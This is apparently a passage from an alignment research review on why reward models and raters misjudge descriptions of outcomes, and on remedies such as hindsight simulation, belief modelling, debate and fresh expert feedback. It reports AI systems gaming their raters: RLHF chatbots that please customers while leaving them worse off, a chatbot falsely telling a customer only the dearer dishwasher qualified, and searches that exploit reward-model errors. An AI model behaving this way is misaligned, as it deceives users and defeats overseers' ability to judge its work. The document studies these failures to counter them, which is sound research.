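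The order of the options did affect some close choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked option A whichever outcome was there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured option B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. In support, they report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This interpretation is reasonable, but a developer who showed each pair in only one order would record an effect of position as a preference between worlds.

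Later tests with stronger rewording found less stability. In the benchmark by Hwang and colleagues, emphasising different values in a dilemma often changed small models' choices. Those dilemmas concern what someone should do, so they don't directly retest the utilities. The results still suggest that checks on typing errors and option labels would miss the kind of rewording that matters most.

### Rating a fixed set of descriptions

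In the experiments on RLHF, the model in training produced the text that people judged, and training favoured whatever flaws they missed. Tyre suggests a way to avoid this in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. A developer could take a fixed collection of descriptions from news reports, fiction or a program that generates them, ask people to score how good each outcome is, and train a reward model on the scores. The ratings would never be fed back to the source of the descriptions, so training would not have shaped any of the text to get past these raters.

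This would remove one source of error from the labels. Others would remain, since journalists and novelists select facts too. In stories, for example, perfectly peaceful societies often have a terrible secret, so a rater who knows the genre may mark down a peaceful society. But these writers aren't adjusting their work to fool these raters, so the false positive rate shouldn't rise as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

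Tyre then raises the main objection himself. Fixing the descriptions protects the raters, but the developer still intends to train an AI system against the reward model, and that system can learn to exploit it as it would have exploited a person.

A simple calculation shows how this happens without any intent to mislead. Suppose the classifier's score for a description is the true value of the outcome plus a random error, and that the true value and the error each vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks a description at random, the expected error is zero. If a system generates 1,000 descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average, and half of it will be error. The outcome it describes will have a true value of about 2.3, which is better than the average of zero but below the highest true value among the 1,000, about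 3.2. But if a few descriptions have very large errors, the search will tend to find those, and almost all of the winning score may be error.

Tyre and Wentworth disagree slightly about what goes wrong in such cases. Wentworth blames situations where the ratings are far off, but Tyre thinks ordinary imprecision can be enough. For example, when Tyre was 20, he tried to read as many pages a day as possible and ended up reading easier books. Either way, a fixed collection is little help to the developer, because it can only show how the classifier performs on descriptions like those it contains. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, which may be quite unlike anything a journalist or novelist has written.

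A system could exploit the classifier even if a separate, honest program described the results of its actions, because it could choose actions whose results sound good when described. Wentworth imagines an AI that in effect aims for a person's approval of snapshots from certain places and times. It would arrange those scenes perfectly and use the rest of the universe to help it do so.

The developer could look for high-scoring descriptions that seem wrong, ask people to label them, and retrain the classifier. This would correct the obvious errors, but the collection would no longer be fixed. Raters would once again be judging text that a system had selected for its high scores, and they would approve the convincing failures.

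### Judging a world in which the description is true

A good reply to many of these worries is that a rater can judge a description without believing it. The developer can ask how good a world would be if the description were true, and the answer can be correct even if no such world exists. The raters who watched the robot hand were right that grasping the object was better than missing it, and were wrong only about which of the two they were seeing.

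On this reading, a label is a *conditional judgment* that if X holds, the world is this good. Raters contribute only their values, and someone else has to make sure that the description is true and complete. This helps because people are bad at spotting misleading text, as the experiments on paltering and RLHF show, and here they wouldn't have to spot it. It also means that a label on a future society can be meaningful even though no one can observe that society. People judge imagined outcomes whenever they choose a career or vote, and many of those judgments are sensible.

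However, the conditional reading doesn't remove the effects of wording, because the difficulty lies in the judgment even when the facts are given. Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem had no reason to doubt the numbers, yet the wording changed their choices. The shoppers in Georgia could accept that the nets would save 200,000 birds and still offer about as much as for 2,000.

The facts that a description leaves out cause a larger difficulty. The rater who gave +7 to the "ninety-five per cent" description made a fair conditional judgment, because they thought that nine in ten of the societies that fit the text would be worth +10 and one in ten would be worth −20. But if an AI system searches for societies with high scores, and forced labour makes it easier to house and feed everyone else, every society it proposes might fit the text and rely on forced labour. The classifier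 would give each one +7, though the rater would give each one −20 if they knew about the forced labour.

The rater made no mistake in this example. The label was right for a typical society that fits the description, but the search selected an atypical one. To give a correct label, the rater would have needed to know how somebody would choose the society. A developer who collects labels on a fixed set can't provide that information, because the search hasn't happened yet.

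Longer descriptions would help because they could mention facts such as forced labour. But if 20 yes-or-no facts matter, there are more than a million possible societies. If each fact raises or lowers the rating by a fixed amount, the developer needs to learn only 20 values. If the facts interact, as they do when a single world government is welcome with elections and frightening without them, the classifier's labels for most combinations will be guesses. The developer also has to know which facts matter, and an AI system may produce arrangements that involve one the developer left out.

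How well other people can verify a description depends on why the rater can't observe the state it describes. If the state is just too large, they can probably verify the description fairly well. Statistical offices already measure incomes, health and lifespans for whole countries, and others can check their work. A rater can give a useful label based on honest, detailed figures if the figures cover what matters and the rater's judgment reflects how large the numbers are.

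A description of a future society is a forecast. Forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve within a few years, but that record may be weak evidence of their accuracy two centuries ahead. A description of a purely hypothetical society is true by definition, so its label can be correct. But the label becomes useful only when somebody claims that a real plan would bring that society about, and that claim is also a forecast.

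The conditional reading helps least when the facts that matter can't be observed. Almost any rater would label the description "ten billion people enjoy their lives" as good, and the label would be right. But if nobody can tell whether beings that act happy feel anything, nobody can know whether that description is true of a particular world. A writer who mistakenly believed that ten billion unconscious copies were happy would use the same description, and the classifier would give it the same score.

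## Methods that make verdicts depend more on the state

Few problems have a solution as simple as the white lines OpenAI added to the robot hand's scene, so researchers have looked for more general methods. Some change when raters give their verdicts or how many descriptions they read. Others change only what the developer does with the labels.

### Waiting for the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays customers' ratings of a chatbot's advice until they know more about its consequences. In ordinary RLHF, a customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, so the rating depends on what the customer expects to happen next, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. RLHS simulates what the customer would do and what would follow, then shows the customer the outcome before asking for a rating.

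The main test used the same kind of simulated shop as *Machine Bullshit*, which later reused models from this project. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. The researchers had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer and simulate the outcomes. For each task, they trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of its comparisons between pairs of conversations. In the *partial hindsight* version, the customer learned only whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

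To measure how well the customer really did, the researchers gave a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning:

| When the customer gave feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
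| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left customers worse off than if they had ignored it and bought nothing, which would have scored 0. Training with hindsight raised the score above 0, even when the small model simulated the outcomes less accurately. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

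They also tried two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

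The ratings in the first row are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not tell which chatbot gave better advice. But the chatbots generated their replies in advance for only ten scenarios, so the results may depend on those scenarios more than you would expect from the number of participants.

These people tested the finished chatbots, and none of their ratings went into the training. To check whether the simulated customer was realistic, the researchers compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten training scenarios. The two agreed in all ten, which is encouraging but also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70 per cent.

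One failure in the paper shows what partial hindsight misses. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although the claim was also false. The simulated outcome covered only the dishwasher the customer had bought, so the customer learned that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain.

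### What the simulator has to get right

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can make mistakes without giving the chatbot an incentive to mislead anyone. The developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, so flattering words can't improve the simulated outcome of a purchase.

This argument covers what the chatbot writes about an action but not which action it recommends. Suppose a simulator predicts that damp-proof paint will keep a wall dry in 80 per cent of cases and that mending the gutter will do so in 75 per cent, when the true figures are 30 and 90 per cent. A chatbot trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes will learn to recommend the paint, which will leave the wall damp in 70 per cent of cases, even if the advice sounds sincere.

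The researchers could check how customers in the shop really fared because a list of features showed whether a television had 8K resolution. Nobody has a list like that for a society 200 years from now, and a simulated future is itself a description, written by a model.

Liang and colleagues prove that a verdict based on N steps of hindsight approaches an ideal verdict as N grows. The steps the rater hasn't seen can account for up to γ^(N+1) of the possible value, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a large-scale state is judged in yearly steps, and each year counts for 1 per cent less than the previous one, γ is 0.99. Ten years of hindsight then leave out up to 90 per cent of the value, and reducing this to 5 per cent would take about 300 years. Real raters can't wait that long, so nearly all the hindsight would have to come from the simulator.

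### Working out what the rater believed

A developer could also accept that raters make mistakes about the state and correct for them afterwards. If the developer knows that raters approved of the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the object, their approval is evidence that grasping is good, and the developer can reward grasping instead of what the hand actually did. Lang, Foote and colleagues explored this idea in small theoretical examples, in which a rater's belief is a probability for every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater believes each one is present, which is closer to how people think.

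In their theory, each feature has a fixed value to the rater, and two sums follow:

rater's score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

The developer knows the scores and wants the true values. A developer who also knows what the rater believed can use the first equation to infer what each feature is worth, and then use the second to calculate the true value of any outcome whose features are known.

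One of their examples concerns a rater who checks computer code for security vulnerabilities and other features. Here is a shortened version with made-up scores:

| Piece of code | What the rater believes | What is true | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works | It works but has a vulnerability | 3 |
| B | It works and is simple | It works and is simple | 4 |
| C | It works but has a vulnerability | It works but has a vulnerability | −2 |

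Suppose the developer has scores for A and B only. Working code is worth 3 and simplicity is worth 1, but the rater never thought they were looking at a vulnerability, so a scorer that rewards vulnerabilities would fit these scores as well as one that penalises them. Adding C fixes the value of a vulnerability at −5, because C's score of −2 is the sum of that value and the 3 for working code. The developer can now work out that A is really worth −2, although the rater still hasn't noticed anything wrong with it.

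An ordinary reward model would do worse with the same labels. If it could detect vulnerabilities, it would be trained on two pieces of code with the same features but scores of 3 and −2. It would probably predict something like the average, 0.5, and so penalize a vulnerability half as much as the rater thinks it deserves.

Lang and Forré prove that this kind of recovery is possible whenever the true features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw. Raters can be wrong about some items, but they need to have considered each important feature in at least one item. Background knowledge can make up for missing labels. In another of their examples, a developer learns a child's taste in stories from three ratings instead of four, because the developer already knows that children's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of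 their liking for moral lessons.

### What the developer would need to know

The theory assumes that the developer knows which features matter to the rater, what the rater believed about each description, and which features each outcome really has. A developer who knew all this about a piece of code would already know where its vulnerabilities were. They would still have to learn how bad the rater considers those vulnerabilities, but this is often easier than finding them.

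Lang and Forré therefore relax the first two requirements. The developer doesn't need the rater's exact list of features if a single linear formula can convert a large language model's internal states into those features, both for what is true and for what the rater believes. As evidence that such a formula might exist, they point to research that has extracted human concepts from language models in a similar way. The model also has to be able to detect whatever matters, including things that no person can detect.

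They consider imitating the rater's mistakes the most speculative part. They suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tuning it to do so. But the experiments with probes found that a model can produce a person's mistaken answer while its internal states still contain the right one. If that happens here, the supposed record of the rater's beliefs will include a vulnerability that the rater missed, and the correction will fail.

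The paper contains no experiments. Its main results assume that raters can give exact scores without random errors, although an appendix extends these results to choices between options.

For large-scale states, the method could recover what people value even when no description mentions it. The rater who read the "ninety-five per cent" description thought there was a 10 per cent chance of forced labour and gave a score of +7. Suppose the same rater reads a vaguer description, thinks forced labour is 50 per cent likely, and gives a score of −5. If a is the value without forced labour and b is the value with it, then:

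0.9a + 0.1b = 7

0.5a + 0.5b = −5

The solution is a = 10 and b = −20, the rater's true values. The developer might get the two percentages by asking for them, as Schubert and colleagues asked people how good they expected the future to be. But to score a particular plan, the classifier still has to predict whether the resulting society would use forced labour, which it can't infer from a rater's values.

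### Requiring equal scores for equal facts

If wording is the problem, a developer can write the same facts in several ways and train the reward model to give each version the same score. One way to do this is to add a term to the usual penalty:

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) + c × (r_first wording − r_second wording)²

The new term is zero when the two wordings get equal scores, and c sets its weight. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases and found that this also made the models more robust to other kinds of rewording.

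*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the same aim but requires no training. A language model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, drafts a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model per question.

The study measured social bias, not judgments of outcomes. Each item in BBQ, one of its tests, is a description of a situation involving two people from different groups, followed by a question such as which of them did something bad. The description doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Each question also has a version with a neutral or positive framing. Lim and colleagues calculated a bias score for each framing and called the difference between the two scores the *framing disparity*. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced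 this disparity by an average of 92 per cent and the bias score by 93 per cent.

The opposite framing seems to matter, at least for some questions. For one Llama model, the disparity on questions about gender was 3.9 at first. It rose to 5.1 when the model only revised its own answer, but fell to 2.5 with all the steps. On questions about disability, it fell from 12.3 to 0.2. On a test of harmful answers, the same model's disparity fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

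A model can do very well on BBQ by becoming more cautious, because one that always answers "unknown" has no bias and no framing disparity. "Unknown" is the right answer when the information is missing. A classifier of outcomes could similarly achieve perfect consistency by giving every society the same score, but it would be useless. Consistency is therefore valuable only alongside evidence that the classifier can still distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

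Someone also has to decide which descriptions are equivalent. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but a person could consistently accept one and reject the other. If a developer forces a classifier to give equal scores to descriptions that differ in meaning, its scores can't reflect that difference.

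### When every wording leaves out the same fact

Suppose a decorator has painted over a damp wall. One report describes the surface as 90 per cent dry, and another as 10 per cent damp. A reward model gives the first a score of 2 and the second a 0. After consistency training, it might give both a 1. But neither report mentions the water behind the plaster, and the wall may deserve a −3. Training has made the scores agree, but both are still wrong. Training on more paraphrases would not fix this, because paraphrases add no facts about the wall.

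Equal scores are also the wrong target for descriptions that select different facts. The "ninety-five per cent" and "five hundred million" descriptions are both true of the imagined society, but a rater who sees only one has good reason to give a different score from a rater who sees only the other. A rater needs to see both at once to deal with selective description.

### Opposed describers

In a *debate*, two people or models argue for opposite conclusions, and a judge decides between them. Each side has a reason to mention facts that the other has a reason to leave out.

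The house with six facts shows how this could help. Suppose a rival decorator who wants the landlord's next contract answers the +6 report with the three worst facts. The landlord then has all six and can reach the correct total of zero, although neither decorator wanted to be fair. Similarly, a rater who reads both descriptions of the imagined society knows that most people live well and the rest do forced labour, and will give the correct score of −20.

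The best-known experiments on debate between language models are in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). They used questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Two models that could see the passage debated the answer, and judges who could not see it read the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

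Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. So debate helped most clearly when debaters could give the judge missing facts, which a rater of selective descriptions also needs.

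In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software checked the debaters' quotations against the passage, so judges could trust that the quoted sentences were in it. Debaters who disagree about a society 200 years from now have no passage to quote. They can expose weak assumptions in each other's forecasts, but the judge may choose the more persuasive forecaster. If neither debater knows whether the inhabitants feel anything, the judge can learn from the debate only that the question is open, which is still better than reading a description that omits the question.

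### Going back to the expert

Better labels don't stop training from pushing a model towards text that the reward model scores too highly. Asking good raters to judge every new answer would prevent this, but it would cost too much. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a compromise:

1. Train the model against a cheap scorer, the *proxy*.
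2. Stop when the expert's scores for the model's answers begin to fall, even though the proxy's scores may still be rising. This is *over-optimisation*.
3. Ask the expert for written feedback on a sample of the latest answers.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, and continue training.

In one test, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research on AI alignment. Stronger Claude models served as the expert, assessing each answer in writing and scoring it. The proxy was another copy of the model being trained.

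Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 expert judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this improvement the cheaper methods achieved:

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
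| Fine-tuning on less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better than rewriting its instructions, which gave no advantage over the original proxy for experiment plans. When the researchers trained the proxy for stories to predict only the expert's scores, without the written comments, over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps after every update. When they used only the comments, the proxy did as well as with both. A plausible reason is that comments can include the reasons an answer is good, which scores and comparisons alone can't.

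Ye and Benton also found that a proxy could still partly agree with the expert while training against it made the answers worse. They found the damage hard to reverse once a model had over-optimised. A developer therefore needs to keep checking with the expert during training rather than rely on a good test result at the start.

The evidence is limited to two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method. The expert was a language model, and people may disagree with one another more or respond differently when they get tired. More importantly, recovering 100 per cent means doing as well as direct training on the expert's verdicts, including any mistaken ones. The expert can read all of a short story, but an experiment plan only describes work that nobody has done, and the expert scored it without finding out whether the experiment would succeed. If the expert overrates a plan, training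 the proxy on fresh verdicts will teach it to make the same mistake.

For large-scale states, the method solves one problem that a fixed set of labels can't. A search for high-scoring societies may repeatedly produce ones that rely on forced labour, with descriptions that don't mention it. An expert who sees these results can notice that they look suspiciously good, ask how the work gets done, and lower the score. This works only if the expert thinks of the right question and someone can answer it.

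The table compares the methods on the three sources of error. "Facts not shown" are facts missing from every description the rater would normally receive.

| Method | Wording | Choice of facts | Facts not shown | Large-scale states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | Helps, because raters judge an outcome as well as the advice | Helps with facts that affect the simulated outcome | Helps if the simulator has the facts | Depends on a forecast that raters can't check |
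| Modelling raters' beliefs | Could help if the model of beliefs includes reactions to wording | Could help, but nobody has tested it in practice | Could correct the values, but the classifier still needs the facts | Could reveal what people value, but not what a plan would lead to |
| Equal scores across wordings | Helps if the wordings really are equivalent | No help | No help | Helps with wording only |
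| Debate | Helps by showing the judge opposite framings | Helps if one side benefits from mentioning the fact | Helps only if a debater knows the fact | Helps with known facts, less with forecasts, and hardly at all with hidden feelings |
| Fresh expert verdicts | Helps if the expert is less sensitive to wording than the proxy | Helps if the expert notices the omission | No help unless the expert can investigate | Shows the expert what a search proposes, but can't confirm it |
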